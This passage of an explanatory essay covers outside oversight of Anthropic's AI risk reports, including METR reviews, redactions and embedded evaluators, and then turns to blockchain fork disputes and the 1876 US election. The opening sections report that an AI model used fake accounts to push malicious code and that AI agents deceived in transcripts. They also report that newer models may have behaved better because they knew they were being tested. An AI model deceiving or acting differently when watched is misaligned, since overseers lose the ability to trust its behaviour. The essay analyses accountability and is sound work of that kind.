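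On 5 November METR reviewed the corresponding chapter of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

For this review METR had much more private information, which it had gathered for a wider study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Even so, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports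 that a similar ambiguity had led Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to disagree about whether newer models had behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

### The right to redact

Each company had some control over what the outsiders could publish, but the terms differed.

| Work | What the company could do before publication | What it did |
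|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry | Limited direct extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details, including about training |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of misalignment risk, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redacted nothing, but suggested changes that led to minor edits |
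| METR's assessment of research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material | Redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it to remove any text, probably because the review contained few secrets. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. In November METR had seen far more, so Anthropic had more to protect. An unused veto could still influence reviewers who know about it, although Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

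In November, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers were told that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold, but they could not see most of the evidence that had mattered to METR.

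Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help other companies do the same, and faster progress is part of what worries METR's readers. But these details also have commercial value, and readers who cannot see them cannot tell how much concern about faster progress and commercial interest each influenced a particular redaction.

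The redactions and the ambiguity of the evidence are separate problems. If Anthropic had published everything, METR would still have been uncertain how to interpret it, but other researchers could have tried to reduce that uncertainty, or at least found out whether they shared it.

### The case for working inside a company

In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

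Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It argues that evaluators who see this information privately can publish evidence and reasoned conclusions that outsiders can use to hold the company to account. Anthropic says these evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. They also need independence, so they should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

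Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for working inside. External evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face inquiry supports it, because the main evidence came from internal records that investigators could not have obtained by questioning the released models.

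Access may not be enough. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. A repeatable test would let a second team check whether the first team's conclusion depended on the evidence or on who examined it.

### Whether METR is independent enough

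Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank cannot opt out. In Gyges's view, METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for such a role.

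METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges questions METR's independence on these grounds, arguing that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models, which the companies would otherwise sell. Some of its support has come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Coefficient Giving funded both the organisation from which METR split off and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the RAND money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

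Gyges contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic. In the Hugging Face inquiry, three people established a lot in six days, which suggests that a small team can do useful work on a narrow question. But they needed AI analysts, which they could not fully check and which the company under investigation had supplied for free. Continuously supervising everything a large developer does would be a much bigger job.

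The most direct evidence about independence is a footnote in METR's report on Hugging Face. The investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls as they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their candour makes them easier to trust, but it also confirms that an evaluator can feel pressure without any threat from the company. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend operationally on the company it assesses, yet an embedded evaluator can do little without that company's continued permission.

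METR's published judgements do not show whether this pressure has distorted its work. In all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the overall rating but criticised the reasoning or evidence. A lenient evaluator might do this, but so might a rigorous one if the risk was low. Anthropic could test which explanation is right by giving the same evidence to a second group without METR's social and financial ties and comparing the two groups' conclusions.

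Gyges's remaining objection is about authority. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. The same would be true of even an evaluator with no ties to anyone, unless a law or contract gave it a right to stay.

### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, argues in the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims. An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to turn out false, and the companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to pass it.

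Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce evidence first. They would work more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for many ways to test them. They would publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. Outsiders could judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. The last benefit partly answers Gyges, because METR's friendships would matter less if anyone could check its reasoning.

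Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, and that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as Cotra can. This seems a little generous. The investigators described their methods but did not publish the instructions they gave to their AI analysts, even though different instructions had produced somewhat better results. Readers also cannot check the transcripts to see whether the summaries described other deceptive acts too mildly.

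METR's November assessment was further from the ideal because Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. It also exposed a difficulty with Cotra's first benefit. Competitors could use published details of a monitoring system to become safer, but they could also use published details of how AI speeds up research to move faster. Judging the risk requires evidence about how quickly AI research is accelerating, and that evidence may contain both kinds of information.

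Publication would not by itself produce a decision. Cotra thinks that permanently reducing the risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, and that people need public evidence before they can agree on those standards. Until then, companies would have to manage their own safety practices and slow down when necessary. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, after the year's incidents.

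Anthropic could act on METR's findings about its own models, and it made some changes. It widened its search for incidents after finding transcripts its first search had missed, and it gave up its veto over the October review. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR's doubt about the early-warning threshold was not binding. Anthropic had written the threshold, had updated it since its previous report, and still decided whether its models had crossed it.

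## Blockchain disputes settled by splitting the network

Anthropic made the final decisions about its models because it owned them, but a public blockchain has no such owner. If its users cannot agree on what the record should contain, they can split the network, and each side can continue with its own version. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 over a theft, even though they could all inspect the record of it line by line.

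### What a blockchain can and cannot settle

A blockchain is a record of transactions, and many independent computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of it. On Ethereum in 2016, as on Bitcoin, operators called miners gathered new transactions into blocks and competed to add the next block by performing calculations that took a lot of computing power. Every node checked each block against the network's rules, which required, for example, that the sender of a payment had signed it and had enough money. When two valid versions of the record circulated at once, nodes followed the one that had taken more calculation to produce. This procedure establishes which valid transactions took place and in what order, but not whether they were legitimate, because a thief who has copied someone's digital key can sign payments just as the owner can. It also cannot resolve a disagreement about the rules, since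 nodes compare only versions that they already accept as valid.

Even an accidental split takes persuasion to repair. *Archy and Anarchic Chains*, a commentary from the day after the Ethereum split, describes how Bitcoin split by mistake in March 2013. Developers, exchanges and the operators of large mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) took about four hours in an online chat to agree which version to keep. A payment company lost several thousand dollars, and one pool lost the income from blocks it had already mined. The losers seem to have accepted this because they had no principled reason to prefer the version they gave up.

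### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. It was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and moves money according to its code. In April and May 2016 it sold voting tokens for about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), about 14% of all ether in existence. The buyers would vote on what to invest in, and anyone who disliked the majority's choices could split off and take a share of the money into a separate "child" fund.

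The mistake was in the code for splitting off, which paid out a departing investor's ether before reducing that investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the contract had updated the balance. The contract kept paying, and the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a child fund.

The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* reports that in the meantime a group of friendly hackers, the Robin Hood Group, used the same flaw to drain about 8.1 million ether into their own child funds, to keep it from other thieves. They could also have pursued the attacker's ether into the attacker's child fund, but the attacker could have followed them out again, and the two sides might have gone on raiding each other indefinitely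 with automated programs.

Some people thought the attacker had done nothing wrong. The DAO's website told investors that the code set the terms and that no other description could add to them. In an open letter, someone purporting to be the attacker claimed the ether as a legitimate reward for using a feature of the contract and threatened legal action against anyone who took it back. *Blockchain* (2017) summarises the wider position, which its supporters call "code is law", as the view that users should accept any behaviour that conforms to the protocol and that nobody should reverse a theft after it happens. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) also holds that the attacker broke none of the contract's algorithmic rules, but does not treat this as settling the ethical question.

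Opponents held that people had joined an investment fund and that the program was a faulty attempt to build one, so the investors' evident purpose mattered more than a programming error. *The Limits of Code Deference* (2021), a law article, asks whether anyone can oblige the users of such ventures always to accept what the code does and never go to court. This question is difficult for those who hold that code is the whole agreement, because a program's ability to carry out a transfer does not show that investors promised to accept every transfer it might make. Evidence of such a promise has to come from outside the code, such as from the statement on the website, and people can dispute what that statement meant.

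The billing company had to reconstruct what its agent did from logs that might be incomplete. In the DAO case, every node held the same full record of the attack, and anyone could read the contract. The parties agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

### The vote on the fork

The first plan was for miners to refuse any transaction that would move the attacker's ether. This plan was a soft fork, a change that only tightens the rules, so nodes running older software still accept the new blocks and a majority of miners can impose it. On 24 June, Szilágyi (2016) put the choice to miners in *DAO Wars*, a post on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development. The developers abandoned the plan within days, after researchers found that attackers could use it to flood miners with work at no cost.

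The remaining option was a hard fork, which allows something the old rules forbid, so nodes that have not adopted the change reject the new blocks however many miners support them. This one would move The DAO's ether, including what the attacker had taken, into a new contract from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens.

On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make it. The foundation would instead choose the default setting in Geth, its widely used Ethereum software, using Carbonvote, a website that weighted votes by the ether each voter held. The count took place about a day later.

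Holders of about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether then in existence voted, a turnout of 5.5%. Of the ether that voted, 87% favoured the fork, and about a quarter of this support came from a single address. Critics objected to that address's influence, but without it the majority would still have been 84%. Their complaint about turnout was stronger, because the winning side represented less than 5% of all ether and holders had very little notice. Several leading Ethereum developers, including co-founder Vitalik Buterin, also had a possible conflict of interest because they had agreed to serve as The DAO's curators.

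The vote could not move any money by itself. In *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), Buterin calls such a vote "loosely coupled" because it shows what people want, but each user still has to install the software that makes the change. In a "tightly coupled" vote, the network carries out the result automatically, and opponents have to organise a fork to escape it. Users can ignore a loosely coupled vote if they believe somebody has bought it. Carbonvote excluded the known addresses of exchanges because exchanges hold ether that belongs to their customers.

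### Who made the decision

The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that the fork had moved about 12 million ether into the recovery contract and that about 85% of miners were working on the new version. Investors had already withdrawn about 4.5 million ether.

The fork left the earlier blocks unchanged, and the attack is still visible in them. It added one transfer that the old rules would not have allowed, so it was closer to a court ordering a thief to return the money than to erasing the record of the theft. Fortune (2016) and many later accounts incorrectly describe the fork as a rollback that rewrote the ledger.

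No single group could have brought this about. The developers wrote the change and, according to Fortune, lobbied for it. The coin vote set Geth's default, so people who updated without making a choice joined the fork. Miners supplied the computation that protects a chain from tampering. In a vote held by one large pool, Ethermine, 75% of the mining power that voted favoured the fork. Exchanges decided which version's coins their customers would receive when they withdrew "ETH", and many chose the new one. Ordinary users and application builders had to run the new software and accept its coins as money.

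Each of these groups had reason to consider what the others would do, because a miner earns nothing useful from coins that no exchange will list, and an exchange has little reason to list coins that nobody mines. Buterin's essay describes governance as a set of signals that help people act together in such situations, an idea he later developed into a theory of legitimacy. Six days after the fork, Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation would focus its resources on the new version, citing the coin vote and the number of applications that had moved to it. The foundation also held the Ethereum trademark, so the new version kept the name.

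*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) concludes that a fairly small group of influential people coordinated an emergency intervention, and that miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified it by adopting it. This seems right, provided that "ratified" allows for the pressure on latecomers to follow everyone else. *Why do public blockchains need formal and effective internal governance mechanisms?* (Yeung and Galindo Chacon, 2019) describes Ethereum's core developers as having similar informal power in general. It draws on Hart's account of law to argue that a community cannot govern itself reliably through code alone. The community also needs recognised ways to change its rules and decide disputes, which neither Ethereum nor Bitcoin had.

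The case supports the weak form of the social-choice claim more clearly than the earlier cases, because incomplete evidence cannot explain the disagreement. It also offers some support for the strong form. People who had invested in The DAO stood to gain from the fork, and together they had put in a seventh of all ether. But their interest does not explain all the support for the fork, because many people who had not invested also had reason to worry about the attacker keeping the money. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) points out that Ethereum planned to replace mining with a system in which people's influence depends on how much ether they own. With roughly 5% of all ether, the attacker would have become one of the most powerful participants.

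### The survival of Ethereum Classic

A minority of miners continued with the old version, which took the name Ethereum Classic, and within days the exchange Poloniex began trading its coins. In its *Declaration of Independence*, the Ethereum Classic community promised to continue a blockchain free from censorship and "third party interference". Everyone who had held ether before the fork now owned the same number of coins on both networks, so supporters of either side could sell their coins on the network they opposed.

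On Ethereum, the 3.6 million disputed ether went back to the investors, while on Ethereum Classic the attacker kept the same number of coins. Each decision about who was entitled to the money is final on its own network, and no body has authority over both networks to choose between them.

The old network also saw some interference, when Poloniex, a private company, stopped a sale that the ledger's rules allowed. The fork had not changed the old network's copy of the coins that the Robin Hood Group had rescued. In August 2016, the group sent 2.9 million of them to Poloniex to sell for the new version's ether. It had converted 14% when Poloniex froze the rest. Later that month Poloniex returned the coins, and the group set up a contract on Ethereum Classic to refund the investors.

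The split also left Ethereum Classic with much less mining power than Ethereum, which made it cheaper to attack. In January 2019 and August 2020, attackers gained control of most of its mining power and spent the same coins twice, taking about $1.1 million the first time and more than $7 million the second. The network was still running in November 2026.

### Augur's built-in fork

Ethereum's users had to improvise their fork in about a month, but Augur, a prediction market that runs on Ethereum, makes a fork the last stage of its ordinary procedure. In a prediction market, people trade shares in the possible outcomes of an event. If one trader pays 0.7 ether for a share of Yes and another pays 0.3 for a share of No, whoever is right can collect the whole ether. The program therefore needs a mechanism, called an oracle, that supplies information about what happened in the outside world.

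*Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015; revised 2018) assigns this job to holders of a token named REP, short for reputation. The person who creates a market names a reporter, who has three days after the event to state the outcome and must stake some REP on it. If the reporter fails to do so, anyone may report instead. The answer is then open to dispute for seven days and becomes final if nobody disputes it successfully.

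To overturn the current answer, challengers must together stake a bond of 2A − 3S on a different one, where A is the total REP staked on all answers so far and S is the amount already staked on the answer the challengers prefer. For example, if the first reporter stakes 100 REP on Yes and nobody has staked anything on No, challengers must stake 200 REP on No to overturn the answer.

| Round | Challengers back | A | S | Bond (2A − 3S) | Stakes if they fill the bond |
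|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 100 | 0 | 200 | Yes 100, No 200 |
| 2 | Yes | 300 | 100 | 300 | Yes 400, No 200 |
| 3 | No | 600 | 200 | 600 | Yes 400, No 800 |

If a week now passes without another successful dispute, the answer is No. Those who backed No recover their 800 REP and divide the other side's 400, a profit of 50%. Anyone who corrects a false answer can expect the same return if the correction lasts, because under the formula a successful challenge always leaves the new answer with twice as much stake as all the others combined. Small holders can pool their tokens to fill a bond.

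If the same two answers keep alternating, the bond doubles every round from the second round on. A fork begins when challengers fill a bond larger than 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million in existence. Starting from a stake of 100 REP, the bond is 153,600 in round 11 and 307,200 in round 12, so the twelfth successful dispute causes a fork after about three months of argument.

Augur then creates a separate "universe" for each possible outcome, including one for "Invalid", which applies when the question was ambiguous or none of the listed answers is correct. Holders can move their REP into one of these universes at any time but cannot move it back, and only REP moved during the forking period counts towards the result. The period lasts up to 60 days and ends early if more than half of all REP moves to one universe. People who staked REP on an answer during the dispute can move that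 stake only to the matching universe. When the period ends, the universe with the most REP wins. Its answer decides who gets the bettors' money, and nobody can appeal. Holders in the other universes keep their tokens, but those tokens are separate from the winning universe's and can no longer earn fees from its markets.

### Why forks should be rare

A fork suspends the settlement of every other Augur market for up to two months and forces wallets and exchanges to update their software. Peterson and colleagues call it "the nuclear option" and rely mainly on the threat of it. They argue that traders will not bet in a universe whose reporters have lied, so REP in that universe will earn no fees and become worthless. Holders who foresee this will move their tokens to the true universe if a fork occurs. A liar who expects this has no reason to pay for escalating bonds, and honest challengers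 can confidently put up bonds against false answers. Most disputes should therefore end in an early round.

The argument works only if a successful lie would cost the attacker more than it earned. An attacker could gain at most all the money in Augur's unsettled markets, plus the money in any outside bets that copy Augur's results. To win the fork, the attacker must move at least as much REP to the false universe as honest holders move to the true one. If honest holders move a share q of all M tokens, the attack costs at least (P − F) × q × M, where P is the price of a token before the fork and F is its price in the false universe. The attack is impossible if q is more than half.

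Peterson and colleagues assume that F is zero, that at least 20% of REP moves to the true universe, and that outside bets total at most half of Augur's own. If unsettled markets hold $10 million, an attacker could then gain up to $15 million. For a fifth of all REP to be worth that much, all of it must be worth $75 million, or 7.5 times the money at stake in Augur's markets. When REP is worth less than its target, Augur raises its fees to push the price up. Peterson and colleagues concede that nobody can ever be certain the system is secure, because nobody can measure the outside bets.

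The threat of a fork is weakest in disputes about standards, where people most need someone to decide, because F may not be zero. Assuming that F is zero is reasonable when the question is who won a football match, because everyone can see which universe has the false answer. If informed people disagree about the answer, some traders may be willing to bet in either universe, and both kinds of token will keep some value. If a token in the losing universe keeps half its former price, the attack costs half as much, and REP must be worth 15 times the money at stake instead of 7.5.

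Peterson and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which the creator of a market names her own website as the source for the answer. If she changes the answer on the site after every round, people who honestly consult it will keep filling bonds for answers that are out of date a week later, and they may lose money. The procedure depends on the question having a stable answer. The "Invalid" outcome provides some protection, because it pays the same amount for every share and avoids forcing a Yes or No on a badly written question.

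### UMA and the Polymarket disputes

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, settles many of its questions through a system named UMA, which has no built-in fork. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it. If somebody does, UMA holders who have staked their tokens hold what Buterin calls a tightly coupled vote, and the result determines who receives the money.

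In March 2025 UMA's voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Traders had bought and sold about $7 million worth of shares in the question. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that somebody proposed the answer Yes although public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but the voters upheld it. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

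Critics claimed at the time that one large holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes. Even if they were right, other voters must have supplied the rest of the majority. Some may have thought Yes was correct, and others may have voted Yes to avoid the penalty UMA imposes on people who vote with the minority. Polymarket said the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused to refund users because the market had not malfunctioned. This was much like the position of Hart's players, who think the scorer has made a mistake but still treat the score as final.

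A second dispute, in July 2025, was harder to settle. Traders had staked well over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations described as a suit. UMA's voters decided it was not. Everybody had seen the photographs, so the disagreement was about the meaning of "suit" and how much weight to give the press reports. Two honest groups of voters could easily have disagreed about this, whereas a better-informed or more honest group would probably have decided the minerals case differently.

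Liu and colleagues object that in a system like UMA's, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, so someone who controls the vote cannot be wrong under the rules, which Hart called scorer's discretion. Control can also be profitable. Once the real outcome is clear, shares in the losing answer may sell for two cents each, and someone who buys them and then swings the vote collects a dollar per share. UMA relies on the fear that a corrupt result would reduce the value of its token, but Liu and colleagues point out that this loss does not depend on how much a particular lie earns and does not compensate the people who lost money.

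They make the same criticism of Augur, and it is partly fair. Augur's fork lets token holders move to another version of Augur, called a universe, and is supposed to make a liar's tokens worthless. But the bettors' money goes to the winning universe, so if the wrong one wins, the bettors who were right get nothing back.

Their own design keeps the token vote as a first stage and adds a second, in which trusted reviewers examine challenged votes. If the reviewers find that a vote was wrong, they confiscate the stake behind it and use it to compensate those who lost. The system accepts a disputed market only if voters have staked enough to make cheating unprofitable. In simulations with Polymarket's past data, under ordinary assumptions about the cost of checking evidence, 99% of the accepted markets needed at most about $120 in rewards for voters. Liu and colleagues also found that more than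 half of the challenges in their data arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. A vote can settle these routine cases and leave only the hard ones to the reviewers. But the reviewers now make the final decision, so participants need some reason to trust them. In the suit dispute, the reviewers would have had the same photographs and the same ambiguous word as the voters.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests a panel of language models as another replacement for the voters. The panel could work faster than people on questions that simple data feeds cannot answer. The models could not be bribed in the same way as voters, but they might all make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

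### Reversals and refusals in 2025

Ethereum's developers and users have not repeated the DAO fork, even for much larger thefts. In February 2025 hackers took about 400,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Some well-known figures in the industry asked whether Ethereum could reverse the theft. Tim Beiko, who coordinates meetings of its core developers, explained that this was close to impossible. In 2016 the attacker's ether had been stuck in one contract for weeks, but the Bybit hackers could move theirs at once. Reversing the theft would therefore have disturbed transactions by people who had nothing to do with it.

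The technical difference is probably most of the explanation, but the network also had less at stake. Although the Bybit theft was worth almost 30 times as much in dollars as the DAO theft, it involved only about 0.3% of all ether, compared with more than 4% in 2016. Far fewer users had a direct interest in undoing it.

Three months later, the operators of another network did intervene. Sui is a newer blockchain run by validators instead of miners, and a validator's influence depends on how many coins it and its supporters have staked. In May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. The validators began to ignore transactions from the attacker's accounts, which froze about $160 million before it could leave the network. Validators with about 91% of the stake then voted for an upgrade that transferred the frozen coins without the attacker's signature.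 The money went into an account for repaying users, and no lasting rival network emerged.

Sui's validators took about a week to do what had taken Ethereum's users more than a month. They could act quickly because there were only a little over a hundred of them and they already had a way to vote. For the same reason, critics asked what would stop them from freezing anyone else's money. The vote was much more decisive than Ethereum's in 2016, when the holders of nearly 95% of the ether did not vote. However, it measured the opinion of those with the most coins at stake.

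In April 2025 someone used an administrator's compromised key to create about 112 million ZK tokens on a third network, ZKsync, which is built on top of Ethereum. According to a later governance proposal, ZKsync's Security Council recovered funds through a "safe harbor" agreement with the hacker. The proposal, put to token holders, would let the council convert the recovered ether back into ZK without announcing the timing or method beforehand, so that traders could not take advantage. Nobody had to decide whether the hacker had been entitled to the tokens, because the hacker had agreed to give up the proceeds.

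### What leaving can and cannot do

One objection to a fork is that it leaves the dispute unresolved. After ten years, two networks still record different owners for the DAO money. Yeung and Galindo Chacon add that a community that can end serious disputes only by splitting will remain unstable. Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017 over the size of blocks, and Bitcoin SV split from Bitcoin Cash the following year over much the same issue.

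People with large holdings also have more influence over which side wins. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) reports that a few of the largest holders commonly decide votes in organisations like The DAO, and that low turnout is a widespread concern. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* explains that these holders can impose their preferences more directly than big shareholders in a company, because the code often carries out the vote. Bribery makes the problem worse. Buterin observes that a small holder is very unlikely to change the result, and so loses almost nothing by selling a vote. On the Lisk network, two groups that openly paid their voters held 88 of the 101 elected positions. The holders with the most REP likewise choose the winning universe in an Augur fork.

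A fork does limit what a majority can do to the people it outvotes. Supporters of "code is law" lost the argument about The DAO, but they kept their coins and the old rules without needing anyone's permission. Buterin regards this "credible threat" to leave as the foundation of blockchain governance, because it gives leaders a reason not to push users too far. Leaving helps someone with few coins and no technical skill less than it helps a large mining pool, but small holders in 2016 did receive coins on both networks in proportion to their holdings, as everyone else did.

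How well exit works depends on whether the two sides can both keep what they are fighting over. Buterin's 2021 essay *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, which ForkLog published in translation, compares two cases. If a hostile group took control of a blockchain such as Tezos, its users could copy the whole ledger and carry on, losing only the effort of organising the move. If the group took control of MakerDAO, a lending application, users could copy the program but not the ether inside it, which would stay with the original. (Whether an AI system can be copied in this way depends largely on who has its weights.)

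Nouns DAO, a group that votes on how to spend the proceeds of its digital art sales, adopted a rule that lets dissenters leave with a proportional share of the treasury. In September 2023, members who disliked its spending used the new rule to form a separate group. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that one longtime participant had expected 30% to 40% of the treasury to leave. More than half of the tokens moved to the new group, along with more than $27 million. Within three days, the new group's treasury fell from 16,750 ether to 7,700 as members cashed out. Many of them apparently wanted their money more than a better-run version of Nouns, and the rule let them take it without first winning the argument over spending.

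Polymarket's traders had no such option. Someone who had bet that there would be no minerals deal by April could stop using Polymarket after the vote, or help build a rival with a better oracle. But the disputed money was a single pot, and it had already gone to the people who bet on Yes.

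## The disputed American presidential election of 1876

In the winter of 1876–77, the Democrat Samuel Tilden and the Republican Rutherford Hayes both claimed the American presidency, and some people feared two rival inaugurations. Only one man could hold the office at a time, whereas Ethereum's users could split their ledger and leave each side with a working copy. Congress had no agreed way to choose between the men, so it created a temporary tribunal, which ruled for Hayes by 8 votes to 7.

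### Rival votes from four states

Electors choose the American president. Each state appoints a set number of them, usually by popular vote, and a candidate needs a majority of all the electors, which in 1876 was 185 of 369. Tilden won about 250,000 more popular votes than Hayes and had 184 undisputed electors to Hayes's 165. The other 20 were in doubt: eight from Louisiana, seven from South Carolina, four from Florida and one from Oregon. Tilden needed only one more elector to win, so Hayes had to get all 20.

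In the three Southern states, Republican governments still held power with the federal army's support, and state boards reviewed the local counts. Nagle (2004), in *How Not to Count Votes*, recounts that Tilden's electors led in Louisiana by between 6,300 and 8,957 votes when the board began work. The board threw out 13,211 votes for Tilden and 2,412 for Hayes, on the ground that Democrats had used murder and intimidation to keep Republicans from voting, which put Hayes ahead. In Florida, the board's first count had Hayes ahead by 43 votes. A corrected return from one county then put Tilden ahead by 94, but the board ruled on other disputed returns and declared Hayes the winner by 924.

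In Oregon, by contrast, Hayes had clearly won, but one of his electors, John Watts, was a postmaster, and the Constitution bars federal officeholders from serving as electors. The Democratic governor certified the runner-up, E. A. Cronin, who supported Tilden. Watts resigned from both positions, and the other two Hayes electors then appointed him to fill the vacant elector's seat.

On 6 December rival groups of electors voted in all four states and sent their results to Washington. Under the Twelfth Amendment, the president of the Senate opens the certificates in front of both houses of Congress, "and the votes shall then be counted." The amendment does not specify who counts them, or who chooses between two certificates from the same state. Republicans argued that the choice belonged to the Senate's president, Thomas Ferry, a Republican. Many Democrats argued that neither candidate had a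 majority, in which case the Constitution required the House of Representatives, which Democrats controlled, to elect the president. Each reading had some basis in the text and would have given the presidency to the party that favoured it.

Until shortly before the 1876 election, Congress had a default rule that a disputed electoral vote counted only if both houses approved it. *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 3*, an official collection of congressional rulings, records that in 1873 the House voted 103 to 26 to count Arkansas's electoral votes and the Senate voted 28 to 24 against, so they were excluded. If the rule had still been in force in the 1876 dispute, the Democratic House could have excluded Louisiana's eight votes on its own, and Hayes could not have won without them.

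### A tribunal of fifteen

In January 1877, House and Senate committees tried to design a tribunal that both parties would accept. Members examined every proposal to see which candidate it would favour. Tilden objected to one plan that involved choosing Supreme Court justices by lot: "I may lose the presidency, but I will not raffle for it."

The committees settled on an Electoral Commission of five senators, five representatives and five justices. The ten members of Congress were evenly divided between the parties. The Act identified four of the justices by the judicial circuits they covered, and these four were also evenly divided. They would choose the fifth justice. Everyone expected them to choose David Davis, whose preference between the candidates nobody knew, to join the seven Republicans and seven Democrats.

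The Electoral Commission's *Proceedings of the Commission* reproduces the text of the Act, which set out the procedure. Congress would open the certificates in alphabetical order of the states. If a state had sent only one set of votes, Congress had to count them unless both houses voted to reject them. If a state had sent rival sets, they went to the Commission, and Congress could not move on to the next state until that state's votes had been dealt with. The Commission would decide by majority and give brief written reasons. Its decision would stand unless both houses separately voted to overturn it, which was very unlikely because Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats controlled the House. Neither house could dissolve the Commission or withdraw a member.

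Congress left open the crucial question of whether the Commission could investigate how the states had counted their votes. The Act gave the Commission "the same powers, if any," that the two houses had. According to a contemporary account that Nagle quotes, the Senate rejected, within the same hour, a proposal to permit such an investigation and another to forbid it. The vagueness made agreement easier because each party could hope to win the point later. Congressional Democrats voted 186 to 18 for the bill. Republicans voted 85 to 52 against it, and Hayes thought the Commission was unconstitutional.

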